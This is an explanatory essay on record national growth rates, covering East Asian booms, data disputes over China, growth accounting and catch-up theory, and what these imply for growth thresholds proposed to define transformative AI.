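# The fastest national growth on record and what it implies for AI growth thresholds

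## What counts as a growth record, and what must an AI growth threshold rule out?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. Some AI forecasters call AI "transformative" once output grows faster than a stated rate. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put that rate at roughly 20–30% a year for the whole world, about ten times the current pace. Her colleague Davidson (2021) defined "explosive growth" as anything above 30% a year in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*.

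Such a definition is appealing because it does not require agreement on what intelligence is, and statistical agencies already publish growth figures. But economies have grown very fast without AI, by copying richer countries, rebuilding after a war, mobilizing for one, or discovering oil. A threshold within reach of those causes will produce false positives, cases in which growth crosses the threshold although AI has not transformed the economy. A very high threshold can produce false negatives, cases in which AI transforms the economy but growth stays below the threshold. Choosing between the two errors requires knowing how fast economies have grown before, and the answer depends heavily on how one measures growth.

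### The terms

Real GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Statisticians count only the value each producer adds, so they don't count flour again as part of the price of bread. GDP per capita is real GDP divided by the population. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP.

A frontier economy has productivity at or near the highest in the world. It has few methods left to copy, so it must invent new ones to grow. A follower economy is well below the frontier and can grow by adopting existing methods and adding capital, meaning machines, buildings and roads. The United States usually represents the frontier. By Davidson's figures, frontier GDP per capita has grown about 2% a year since 1900. World GDP grows somewhat faster because it also reflects population growth and catch-up by follower economies.

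### How growth compounds

Growth compounds, so a small change in the annual rate greatly changes output over time. At a constant rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
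| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 32.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | about 706 |

At 30% annual growth, output per person rises nearly fourteenfold in ten years, which is more than it rises in twenty-five years at 10%. At the 2% typical of frontier economies, the same rise would take more than 130 years. These comparisons hold only if the rate lasts. One year at 30% followed by a return to normal growth leaves an economy only 30% bigger.

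### Three choices behind every record

**Total or per person.** Total output grows when people become more productive or when there are more of them. The exact relation is (1 + growth of GDP) = (1 + growth of GDP per capita) × (1 + population growth), and for small rates GDP growth is approximately the sum of the other two. The difference between total and per-person growth matters most in poor countries with young populations. Werker (2012), in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, searched World Bank data for 1960–2010 and found 33 episodes in which a country's total GDP grew by an average of at least 10% a year over eight years. Population in those countries grew by an average of 2.78% a year. With that population growth, 10% growth in total GDP is about 7% growth per person.

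Neither measure is uniquely correct. Growth per person is closer to what most people mean by an economy becoming more productive. Cotra's and Davidson's definitions use growth in total output, which includes growth from having more workers.

Growth records are higher over short windows, because a country is more likely to have one lucky year than twenty-five. Werker's eight-year test requires output to rise by at least 114% over the period, an average of 10% a year, so growth can fall below 10% in some years. For a longer window, *The Ingredients of Sustained High Growth*, an article on the findings of the international Commission on Growth and Development, counts 13 economies since 1950 that averaged 7% or more for at least 25 years. South Korea, often cited as an economic miracle, is not among Werker's 33 episodes.

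Growth is normally measured from the previous year's output, so recovery from a collapse can look like spectacular growth. An economy that has lost half its output must grow 100% just to get back to where it was. Liberia is on Werker's list for 1992–2004, when it was recovering from what he calls a catastrophic loss in income. Peak-relative growth is instead measured from the economy's highest previous output, so it excludes rebound growth, which only restores what was lost.

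*Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) uses a similar test. It looks for eight-year periods in which GDP per capita grew by at least 3.5% a year and at least 2 percentage points faster than before, and requires output afterwards to exceed its peak before the episode. This last condition excludes pure recoveries, but if output recovers and then passes its earlier peak, the measured growth rate still includes the recovery because it starts from the low point.

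An invented country shows how much the three choices can affect measured growth. Its output falls from 100 to 50 in the two years after a disaster, recovers to 65, 78, 90 and 100 over the next four years, and then grows by a steady 4% a year. Population grows by 2% a year throughout. The table gives the country's annual growth under each combination of choices. The ten- and twenty-five-year windows begin either at the low point or at the old peak. In the top row, the figures on the right are for the best year after output passes that peak.

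| Window | Total, from last year or the low point | Per person, same base | Total, from the old peak | Per person, from the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single year | 30.0% | 27.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Ten years | 9.7% | 7.6% | 1.6% | −0.4% |
| Twenty-five years | 6.3% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

All twelve numbers are correct, but they support different judgments of this country's growth. The first column shows a year of 30% growth, right at the threshold above which Davidson calls growth explosive. Growth averages 11.2% over the eight years from the low point, enough to put the country on Werker's list. The last column shows that its citizens are still a little poorer than at the peak, ten years later.

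Real countries' growth figures show the same spread without any disaster. Werker lists China's total output as growing at double-digit rates from 1977 to 2010. The economist Branko Milanović, quoted by Tooze in *Modern growth surges*, puts China's growth per person at 8.1% a year for 1978–2022. Hausmann and his co-authors put it at 6.7% a year for the eight years from 1978. The two per-person figures differ partly because they cover different years and partly because of the data.

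### Where the numbers come from

Nearly all growth figures start with national accounts, the official statistics that each country's statistical agency compiles. Their start dates vary by country; the American annual series begins in 1929. The World Bank collects them in its World Development Indicators, from 1960 onwards. The Penn World Table, which economists at the Universities of Groningen and California now maintain, converts them into internationally comparable figures. Its latest edition, *Penn World Table version 11.0* (Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer, 2025), covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023. The Maddison Project, which continues the work of the late economic historian Angus Maddison, covers earlier periods. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) includes 169 countries up to 2022, and its estimates for some countries go back to the year 1 (Our World in Data,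 *GDP per capita*, 2025).

A dataset's start date alone affects which growth rates count as records. World Bank data start too late to cover either world war or the reconstruction after the second.

Even where the data sets overlap, they can give very different growth figures for the same country. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compares the growth of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999 in two successive versions of the Penn World Table, 6.1 and 6.2. Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing in version 6.1 and the second-fastest in version 6.2, released four years later. The underlying national accounts were almost the same, and no new international price survey had taken place in between.

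The two versions disagreed because of how the table calculated growth. Prices differ between countries, and services in particular are cheap in poor ones, so the table values each country's output at common international prices. Its growth rate was an average of the growth of consumption, investment and government spending in the national accounts, weighted by each one's share of spending at international prices. When the estimated prices change, the weights change, and so does the growth rate, even though nothing has changed in the country. The disagreement was larger for small economies and far larger over short periods. The gap between the two versions' growth rates had a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of 5.39 percentage points over a single year, when average growth was under 2%, and 1.08 points over 29 years.

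That is a reason to distrust a record that rests on one year in one small country. It also casts some doubt on the table in *Growth Accelerations*, which uses version 6.1. The table's fastest growth is Haiti's, at 12.7% per person a year from 1990. That period included a military coup and an international trade embargo, so bad data is a more likely explanation than a boom.

Later versions of the Penn World Table deal with the problem by offering several series for different purposes. For comparing growth, Feenstra and colleagues recommend the one that takes its growth rates directly from national accounts. The 2018 edition of the Maddison Project also has separate series for comparing income levels and comparing growth. In *Rebasing 'Maddison'*, Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018) give the example of Switzerland in 1872, when its GDP per capita was 67% of the American level in the income-level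 series and over 150% in the growth series. They warn against calculating growth rates from the income-level series.

Measured growth also depends on how GDP is calculated. *On the measurement of growth over the long run* (Guthmann, 2025) applies five methods of calculating GDP to a hypothetical economy that produces only food and manufactured goods, with productivity rising by 1% a year in food and 5% in manufacturing. Measured growth over thirty years ranged from 3.86% to 4.85% a year, which compounds to a 3.1-fold increase at the low end and a 4.1-fold increase at the high end. The highest figure came from valuing all output at first-year prices, when manufactured goods were still expensive and the fast-growing sector therefore had the most weight. Correcting for improvements in quality, as American statisticians do, also raised the rate. China long used a set of fixed base years instead,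 so differences between official Chinese and American growth rates partly reflect differences in method.

Guthmann also argues that the Maddison data overstate growth after 1950 relative to earlier growth. If he is right, the gap between the post-war records and earlier growth is somewhat smaller than it seems.

China's official growth figures are disputed. Until recently the Penn World Table replaced them with lower estimates by the economist Harry Wu. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025) reports a return to the official series. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* attributes the gap to services such as education, finance and health care, where Wu assumed no growth in output per worker and the official figures imply 5–6% a year. The switch moved China from 83rd in the world to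 sixth for growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain) between 2009 and 2019. Robert Inklaar, one of the table's editors, had several reasons for the change, including that some of Wu's assumptions had become less convincing and that researchers stop using a database whose numbers they cannot trace. These reasons don't prove the official series right, but a threshold that exceeds China's record on the official figures will also exceed it on Wu's, so the higher series is the safer one to use here.

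### The ordinary causes

Four causes of fast growth have nothing to do with AI, and a useful threshold must lie beyond their reach:

- Catch-up growth occurs when a follower economy closes part of its gap with the frontier, which can go quickly because learning an existing method takes less time than inventing one.
- Rebuilding after a war or disaster produces rebound growth, as in the invented country above.
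- War mobilization raises output when a government puts idle workers and factories to work and pushes the rest harder.
- A level shift is a one-time jump in measured output, such as a new oil field, after which growth returns to normal.

Natural resource exports drove or enabled 17 of Werker's 33 episodes, and recovery from conflict contributed to nine. Werker points out that some of the resource growth is an accounting effect, because GDP includes the market value of the oil a country extracts and so rises when production starts, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Market reforms, which figure in 13 episodes, mostly help a follower economy catch up faster.

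Post-war recovery and oil can also combine, and the list gives both as explanations for growth in Angola, Azerbaijan, Nigeria and the Republic of the Congo. A country with both at once could cross a threshold set just above the fastest pure recovery or the fastest pure oil boom, even without AI.

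## How fast did the East Asian economies grow, and for how long?

East Asian economies hold the records for sustained fast growth, excluding resource booms and recoveries from war. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and China could grow this fast because they all began as follower economies. Their growth rates depend on the start and end years chosen, so comparing them requires a common rule for choosing those years.

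Pritchett and Summers (2014) use such a rule for growth per person in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. A statistical procedure finds the years that best divide each country's GDP per capita into stretches of roughly steady growth, none shorter than eight years. The first break in a country's series counts only if growth shifts by at least 2 percentage points. They list 28 episodes in which growth rose above 6% per person a year. The data come from Penn World Table 7.1, an older edition, and stop in 2010.

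The per-person figures in the table below come from that list, except for Hong Kong's. The figures for total output cover longer periods and come from the economists Kim and Lau, as reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*. Kim and Lau do not cover China, so its total output figure comes from Werker's search for double-digit growth.

| Economy | Fast years | Growth per person | Output per person multiplied by | Growth of total output | Total output multiplied by |
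|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 2.6 | 6.7% (1957–1990) | 8.5 |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.9% | 7.0 | 8.6% (1960–1990) | 12 |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 8.1 | 8.7% (1953–1990) | 22 |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9% | 2.5 | 8.9% (1964–1990) | 9.2 |
| Hong Kong | 1966–1990 | about 6% | 4.1 | 7.8% (1966–1990) | 6.1 |
| China | 1977–2010 | 8.2% | 13.5 | about 10% (1977–2010) | 23 |

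The rows for South Korea and China each combine two episodes, because growth sped up partway through. South Korea grew by 6.3% per person a year until 1982 and by 8.4% from 1982 to 1991. China grew by 7.6% until 1991 and by 8.6% from 1991 to 2010.

The episodes also give a fair idea of each economy's best decade. Japan's growth was the fastest, averaging 9.0% a year over eleven years. China averaged 8.6% over nineteen years, so its best ten were probably somewhat faster than that. South Korea grew 8.4% a year for nine years and Singapore 7.9% for twelve. Taiwan grew more slowly, but its growth lasted 32 years and multiplied income per person by eight, compared with 2.6 in Japan's eleven years.

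Hong Kong is missing from Pritchett and Summers' list. Its population grew by about 1.6% a year, so Kim and Lau's figure of 7.8% total growth works out to roughly 6% per person, right at the list's cut-off. The list also includes only episodes that began with an acceleration, so it can miss an economy that was already growing fast when its data began.

Historians usually date Japan's boom from the mid-1950s to the oil crisis of 1973, which is longer than the statistical procedure allows. Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese output per person rose from $1,921 in 1950 to $11,434 in 1973, at 1990 prices. That is an average of 8.1% a year for 23 years, though the early years include recovery from the war.

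Werker found that total output grew by an average of 10% or more a year over eight-year periods in Japan (1960–1969), Hong Kong (1960–1968), Singapore (1962–1975) and China (1977–2010). South Korea fell short, and Taiwan is absent because the World Bank does not publish figures for it. Werker joined overlapping eight-year periods into single episodes, so growth over a whole episode can average slightly less than 10%, as may be the case for China's "about 10%" in the table.

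Singapore's economy is well documented, but its measured growth still depends heavily on the choice of series. The Penn World Table's national-accounts series, in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Singapore*, shows output growing by 6.4% a year from 1960 to 1966 and shrinking by almost 4% in 1964. FRED's *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for Singapore* shows growth of 11.8% a year over the same six years and no recession. Only the first series is meant for comparing growth, and using the second would nearly double Singapore's rate.

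### The thirteen economies that grew 7% for 25 years

The Commission on Growth and Development, led by the Nobel laureate Michael Spence, used a lower growth threshold than Werker's but over a much longer period. Its final report, published in May 2008, identified thirteen economies whose total output had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years: Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand.

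The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because each economy can qualify on its own best 25 years. Collins and Bosworth (1996) estimate that total output grew 6.8% a year in China and 5.7% a year in Indonesia between 1960 and 1994. Both rates are below 7%, but both countries pass the test over other periods.

Total output growth also makes the thirteen economies look more alike than they were, because their populations grew at different rates. In Collins and Bosworth's figures, output grew by 7.0% a year in Malaysia and 8.5% in South Korea, while population grew by 2.6% and 1.7%. Output per person therefore grew by about 4.3% a year in Malaysia and 6.7% in South Korea. Over those 34 years, it rose to about four times its starting level in Malaysia and about nine times in South Korea.

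Four of the thirteen economies are outside East and South-East Asia, so growing at 7% a year for 25 years does not require East Asian institutions or an export industry like South Korea's. Two of the four relied heavily on natural resources. Werker attributes Botswana's growth to diamonds and institution building, and Oman's to oil and public investment. Their episodes of double-digit growth lasted 28 and 26 years respectively, longer than any others on his list except China's and far longer than Japan's or Singapore's. Sustained fast growth in total output therefore does not by itself show that an economy has become more efficient at producing things.

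Malta and Brazil had no such windfall. Werker attributes Malta's boom to foreign aid, tourism and industry, in an economy so small that a few hotels and factories could noticeably raise output. Brazil is more informative because it is large. Its fast growth followed financial reform and modernization. Pritchett and Summers estimate that this growth averaged 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, well below the best East Asian rates.

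The Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008) criticized the Commission for studying only the thirteen successes and for equating GDP growth with good growth. Studying only successes is a serious problem when trying to learn which policies cause growth, since other countries may have tried the same policies and failed. It matters much less when looking for the fastest growth on record. The second criticism is about whether growth is worth having, which does not affect a threshold defined in GDP.

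Equatorial Guinea has almost certainly met the 25-year requirement since then, because of oil. Werker reports that its economy grew at double-digit rates from 1989 to 2010. Growth of 10% a year for 21 years multiplies output by 7.4, so the country would meet the requirement even if output then fell by a quarter.

Among countries without a comparable oil boom, Vietnam came close. Its real GDP per person grew 5.0% a year from 1985 to 2005, according to Total Economy Database figures in Science and Engineering Indicators' *Real per capita GDP growth rates, by selected region/country/economy*. With population growth of 1.5–2% a year, its total GDP would have grown 6.6–7.1% a year. India grew more slowly over the same years, at 4.2% per person, but then sped up. Pritchett and Summers count it among the fast growers from 2002, at 6.3%, along with Cambodia from 1998 (6.4%) and Laos from 2002 (7.6%).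 These runs were still going when the data ended, but had lasted only eight to twelve years. To reach 25 years, they would have to continue through the 2020 pandemic.

Ireland grew by 6.4% per person a year from 1987 to 2002, the longest such run in Western Europe. It lasted fifteen years.

### China's surge beside America's

The United States between the Civil War and the First World War is the usual example of a country rising to economic dominance. Tooze compares that period with the Japanese and Chinese booms, using growth rates and populations from Branko Milanović and output figures from the Maddison data.

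| | United States, 1865–1914 | Japan, early 1950s–1991 | China, 1978–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person a year | 1.3% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Average population | 63 million | 105 million | 1.23 billion |
| Output added, 2011 prices | $0.74 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $25.3 trillion |
| Share of world growth | about 30% | just over 10% | about a quarter |

The American rate of 1.3% a year is low by later standards. Maddison estimates a somewhat higher 1.8% for 1870–1913, still less than a quarter of China's 8.1%. Growing at 1.3% for 49 years does not quite double income per person, while growing at 8.1% for 44 years multiplies it by 31.

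The United States, however, had a slightly larger share of world growth than China. The world economy was small and grew slowly in the nineteenth century, adding only about $2.3 trillion in those fifty years, so a country growing at a modest rate could account for almost a third of the increase. China later added eleven times as much as the whole world had then, but global output rose by some $100 trillion between 1980 and the early 2020s. A large share of world growth is therefore weak evidence of a fast national rate.

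Milanović combines speed and size in one number by multiplying each country's average population by the factor by which its income per person grew. China scores 38 billion and the United States 0.13 billion, a ratio of more than 290. The score includes the income people already had at the start. Without that income, China scores about 37 billion and the United States about 0.06 billion, a ratio of more than 600. Most of this ratio comes from compounding and China's population, so it is weak evidence of what annual growth rate an economy can reach.

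The table's 7.1% rate for Japan looks too high. Maddison's estimates for 1950–1989, a period of the same length, imply growth of 5.9% per person a year. Kim and Lau's figure for Japan's *total* output is only 6.7%, even though it includes population growth. Correcting the rate would put China further ahead.

### How reliable are China's figures?

The 8.1% may itself be too high. Maddison wrote in OECD's *The World Economy* that official Chinese estimates exaggerate growth and understate the level of output. The two errors are connected because historians start from an estimate of China's output in a recent year, based on international price surveys, and work backwards using growth rates. Overstated growth therefore makes earlier output look too low.

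China's official growth rates imply that between 1890 and the early 1950s the average Chinese person lived on substantially less than a person needs to survive, which is impossible. This is one reason the Maddison Project, whose notes Our World in Data reproduces, prefers Harry Wu's lower growth estimates. Slower growth implies a higher starting point, so under Wu's estimates Chinese incomes in the 1950s were low but enough to survive on.

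This is a good argument that growth since the early 1950s was slower than officially reported, but it does not show when it was slower. Some of the exaggeration could fall in the decades of central planning before 1978, and the official average for the boom years would then need less correction. The price survey behind the calculation could also be wrong.

China's growth rate from 1985 to 2005 is disputed. Pritchett and Summers' episodes imply 8.3% per person a year, while the Total Economy Database gives 6.6%. The average Chinese person would have been five times as rich in 2005 as in 1985 at the higher rate, and 3.6 times as rich at the lower one. Which country grew fastest also depends on the data set. In the Total Economy Database, China grew by 6.4% a year between 1985 and 1995, behind Thailand at 8.0% and South Korea at 7.8%.

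China's growth is lower still in the Maddison Project's 2020 edition, where output per person rises from $4,000 in 1995 to $13,102 in 2018 (at 2011 prices), or 5.3% a year. Wu's estimates explain part of this low figure, but the Project also adds a constant correction to each country's growth between 1990 and 2011 so that its series matches the 2011 price survey. The correction makes income levels more consistent but growth rates harder to interpret, so 5.3% is better read as a lower limit than as a best estimate.

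China's per-person growth in the boom years probably averaged between 6.5% and 8% a year. The Penn World Table recently returned to using the official series, which is some evidence for the upper end, though its editors did so partly for practical reasons.

### The highest rates over 10, 25 and 40 years

If China's growth figures turn out to be inflated, the record falls only to the next-highest country's rate. The growth rates of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore therefore limit how much the dispute over China can matter. The ranges below run from the second-highest country's rate to the highest credible figure, and exclude oil and mineral exporters.

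| Window | Highest rate per person | Range | Highest rate, total output | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.0% (Japan, 1959–1970) | 8.2–9.9% | above 10% (Japan, Singapore) | 10–12% |
| 25 years | 8.4% (China, 1985–2010) | 7.0–8.4% | about 10% (China) | 8.9–10% |
| 40 years | 8.1% (China, 1978–2022) | 6.2–8.1% | about 9% (China) | 8.6–9% |

Japan's period of fast growth lasted eleven years, and its best ten averaged at most about 9.9% unless output fell in the other year. If the Japanese figure is too high, the next highest that does not depend on Chinese data is South Korea's 8.2% for 1981–1991. The ten-year range for total output is less certain. Singapore's growth in the national-accounts series rose from 7.5% in 1965 to over 13% in 1968, so its best decade probably averaged at least 11%.

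South Korea sets the lower limit for growth per person over 25 years, at 7.0% a year from 1966 to 1991. Singapore sets the lower limit for growth in total output, at 8.9% a year over 26 years. China's 40-year rate for total output is Milanović's per-person rate plus population growth of about 1% a year. Taiwan's total output grew nearly as fast as China's, at 8.7% a year over 37 years.

These margins cover uncertainty about individual countries' figures. A flaw common to all national accounts would shift every row, and Guthmann's comparison of methods suggests the shift could be as large as one percentage point.

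The countries' growth rates differ more over longer periods because only China has kept growing so fast for forty years. South Korea's growth per person averaged 6.2% a year from 1962 to 2002, including the slower years after 1991, which was enough to make the average South Korean eleven times richer.

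## Why can a poorer country outgrow the richest, and what limits its speed?

A follower economy can grow by adding capital and copying methods from richer countries, but both have limits. Because the country starts with little capital, a new machine or road usually adds more to its output than it would in a rich country. That advantage and the scope for copying both shrink as the country gets richer. Adding capital also requires the country to set aside part of its output every year for investment. Economists separate the two sources of growth with a method called growth accounting, which they also use to calculate how much investment a country would need to reach a particular growth rate.

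### How growth accounting works

The method rests on one equation:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

Capital's share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and labour's share is the rest, mostly wages. The shares serve as weights because in a competitive economy each machine or worker earns roughly what it adds to output. If capital's share is 0.4, then 10% more capital raises output by about 4%. Productivity growth is a remainder, so it also includes every error in measuring the other terms.

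Capital grows when investment exceeds the wear and tear on existing capital:

growth of capital = (investment as a share of output ÷ capital measured in years of output) − depreciation

A fast-growing country might invest 40% of its output. If its capital is worth two years of output and loses 5% of its value a year, the capital stock grows by 40 ÷ 2 − 5 = 15% a year. With a capital share of 0.4, that adds 6 percentage points to output growth. Labour growing by 2% adds another 1.2 points, and productivity growth adds 3. Output therefore grows by 10.2% a year, about the rate China averaged during its boom.

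The country cannot keep this up, because its capital is growing faster than its output. After about twenty years, capital is worth three years of output. Investing the same 40% of output then increases capital by only 8.3% a year, because there is more capital to maintain and add to. Output growth falls to 7.5%, after averaging about 8.5% over the twenty years.

Growth would eventually settle at 7%, which is labour growth (2%) plus productivity growth (3%) divided by labour's share (0.6), or 2% + 5%. Investing 60% of output instead of 40% would make the country richer and speed up its growth for some decades, but the long-run rate would still be 7% because it does not depend on the investment rate.

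### How much investment would 15% or 30% growth take?

The same equations can be solved for the investment needed to reach a chosen growth rate. In the table, labour always grows by 2% a year, depreciation is 5% and capital's share is 0.4.

| Growth of output | Investment needed: capital worth 2 years of output, productivity growth 3% | Investment needed: capital worth 3 years, productivity growth 3% | Investment needed: capital worth 2 years, productivity growth 6% | Productivity growth needed if investment is 40% and capital is worth 2 years |
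|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 59% | 24% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 64% | 96% | 49% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 139% | 209% | 124% | 22.8% |

The growth equation is an approximation that is most accurate at low growth rates. With exact compounding, the first column's figures for 15% and 30% growth rise to about 66% and 157%.

Real economies have invested much less than 64% of output. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) covers Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The highest investment rate in it is Singapore's, which rose from 11% in 1960 to 47% in 1984 and then fell. South Korea's was approaching 40% by 1991, and Taiwan's never went above 27%.

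Even an investment rate of 64% would produce 15% growth only briefly. Capital would grow by 27% a year at first, and within five years there would be so much of it that output growth would have dropped to about 11%.

Growth of 30% a year would require the country to invest more than it produces. Even if it consumed nothing, it would have to borrow 39% of its output from abroad each year. If it consumed 60% of its output, it would have to borrow nearly as much as it produced. Foreign companies might put in that much to develop a large oil field in a small country, but it is hard to see who would invest that much in an ordinary economy.

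These results depend on the starting point and on capital's share. If capital is worth only one year of output, investing 40% of output gives growth of 18.2% in the first year, but growth falls below 15% by the third year as capital builds up. In Singapore, capital's share was about 0.53. With that share, 15% growth requires investing 52% of output, which is closer to what Singapore managed but still above it.

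Faster productivity growth matters far more than extra investment, because its effect does not wear off in the same way. With investment at 40% of output and productivity growing by 7.8% a year, output and capital both grow by 15% a year. Capital stays equal to two years of output, so this growth could continue as long as productivity kept rising at that pace. But 7.8% is nearly double the fastest rate in Young's comparison of national studies, Japan's 4.1% a year from 1952 to 1973. West Germany came next with 3.7%.

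Young estimates that Singapore's labour input grew by 5.7% a year, counting improvements in education. A country that combined this labour growth with Singapore's peak investment rate and Japan's productivity growth, starting with capital worth two years of output, would grow by about 15% a year at first and eventually slow to about 13%. No country in these studies combined all three. The calculation assumes that people do the work, so AI able to replace workers would change the labour term.

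South Korea came close to being such an economy, but only outside agriculture and only between 1966 and 1970, when non-agricultural output grew by about 15.5% a year. By Young's estimates, capital grew by more than 20% a year and labour by more than 10%, while productivity rose by only about 1%. Labour could grow that fast because workers were leaving farms. Agriculture grew much more slowly, so growth in the economy as a whole was lower.

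### Did East Asia grow through investment or productivity?

Sarel (1995) calculated in *Growth in East Asia* that by 1990 the average South Korean was 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average person outside Asia. Many economists assumed that productivity must have risen unusually fast. If so, another country that learned even faster might grow faster still, but growth that came mostly from adding workers and machines would run into the limits shown in the worked example.

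Young tried to measure which it was. He counted capital by type, from houses to machinery, and workers by sex, age and education, using thousands of pages of unpublished census tables. The journal version, Young (1995), attributes a fundamental role to this accumulation of capital and labour. The contributions to growth in the table below are derived from the 1994 draft, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones. The last column gives rival estimates of productivity growth by the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh.

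| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Productivity growth (Young) | Productivity growth (Hsieh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 8.5% | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| South Korea, 1966–1990, excluding agriculture | 10.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990, excluding agriculture | 9.1% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

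Contributions are in percentage points a year. Hsieh's estimates cover roughly 1970 to 1990.

In Singapore, the extreme case, the share of the population in work rose from 27% to 51%, and the share of workers with at least a secondary education rose from 16% to 66%. Young estimated that productivity growth contributed nothing to the country's growth. He called the resulting gains one-shot increases, since a country that has brought half its population into work cannot do so again.

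The economist Paul Krugman brought the argument to a wide audience in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, a 1994 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He compared Singapore with the Soviet Union, which had grown quickly in the 1950s by building factories and moving people into them, while efficiency improved slowly. Western observers had assumed that this growth would continue and expected the Soviet economy to overtake America's. Krugman argued that people predicting Asian dominance were making the same mistake.

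The comparison fits Singapore much better than the other three. Even on Young's figures, productivity in Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea grew faster than the 1.4% a year he lists for the United States between 1947 and 1973. *Economic Growth in East Asia* (Kim and Lau) attributes 14% of South Korea's growth and 49% of America's to technical progress, but South Korea's total growth was nearly three times as fast, so technical progress added about 1.2 percentage points a year there, against 1.5 in America. *Sources of East Asian Growth* (Hahn and Kim, 2000) found that East Asian productivity growth was moderate compared with rich countries but high compared with other developing regions.

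Another problem with concluding that investment caused the growth is that growth accounting counts growth made possible by better methods as part of capital's contribution. When the country in the worked example settles at 7% growth, capital contributes 2.8 points, or 40% of the total. But capital keeps growing at 7% only because productivity and the workforce keep growing too. If productivity stopped rising, growth in both capital and output would eventually slow to 2%, whatever the investment rate.

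*What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (Hsieh, 2002) challenged Young's numbers by measuring productivity from prices instead of quantities. Everything an economy produces becomes income for somebody, so wages, returns to capital or both must rise if output grows faster than inputs. Productivity growth therefore equals labour's share times the growth of real wages, plus capital's share times the growth of the real return to capital. With consistent data, the two methods give the same answer.

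Hsieh found that the return on capital in Singapore had stayed constant, but the national accounts implied that it should have fallen sharply. They showed capital growing much faster than output while its share of income stayed fairly stable. If capital receives half of all income, for example, and grows from two to three years of output, its return before depreciation drops from 25% to about 17%. Either Singapore had accumulated less capital than its accounts showed, or the returns Hsieh measured were unrepresentative of the economy.

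Fernald and Neiman (2011) give good reasons for the second explanation. Singapore's government favoured some firms, many of them foreign, with subsidies and low taxes, and some firms earned monopoly profits. The returns Hsieh used cover only unfavoured firms. Monopoly profits were also falling relative to capital, which lowered the return implied by the national accounts. After allowing for both, Fernald and Neiman estimate that technology in Singapore worsened slightly over two decades. The favoured firms' output grew by nearly 10% a year even though their technology got worse.

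This supports Young on Singapore, but precise figures are still hard to defend. Singapore's statisticians left at least 40% of recorded industrial output unadjusted for price changes. Taiwan's statisticians assumed that government employees became more productive each year, and Young's correction for this lowered estimated productivity growth from 2.4% to 1.9%. The two methods also disagree about the years after the boom. *Singapore's Productivity Puzzle*, a paper from the country's trade ministry, again finds higher productivity growth for 1997–2009 with Hsieh's method than with Young's.

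The dispute has limited bearing on the fastest possible growth. Even the highest estimate on either side, Hsieh's 3.7% for Taiwan, is less than half the 7.8% that 15% growth would require with investment at 40% of output.

### Does a larger gap allow faster growth?

Growth accounting takes productivity growth as given. Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed a simple rule for how fast a follower can learn. In Lucas (2009), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, the growth of income per person in an open economy depends on its distance from the leader:

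follower's growth = leader's growth × (leader's income ÷ follower's income)^θ

The exponent θ measures how strongly knowledge spreads. If it is zero, the follower grows only as fast as the leader and never catches up. If it is above zero, the follower starts fast and slows as the gap closes. The table uses two illustrative values of θ and an assumed growth rate of 2% a year for the leader.

| Leader's income ÷ follower's | Follower's growth, θ = 1/2 | Follower's growth, θ = 2/3 |
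|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 14.7% |

A poor country that starts catching up later can grow faster, because the richest country has pulled further ahead in the meantime. If its income stagnates for 35 years while the richest country's doubles, it could then grow 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as it could have at the start.

There is some historical support for this. In *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, Parente and Prescott (2004) counted the years each of 56 countries took to go from 10% to 20% of America's 1985 income per person (about $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 dollars). The median was 45 years for countries that reached the lower level before 1950 and 15 years for those that reached it later, equivalent to growth of about 1.6% and 4.7% a year. The pattern was similar when they started the count at 5%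 or 20% of the American level.

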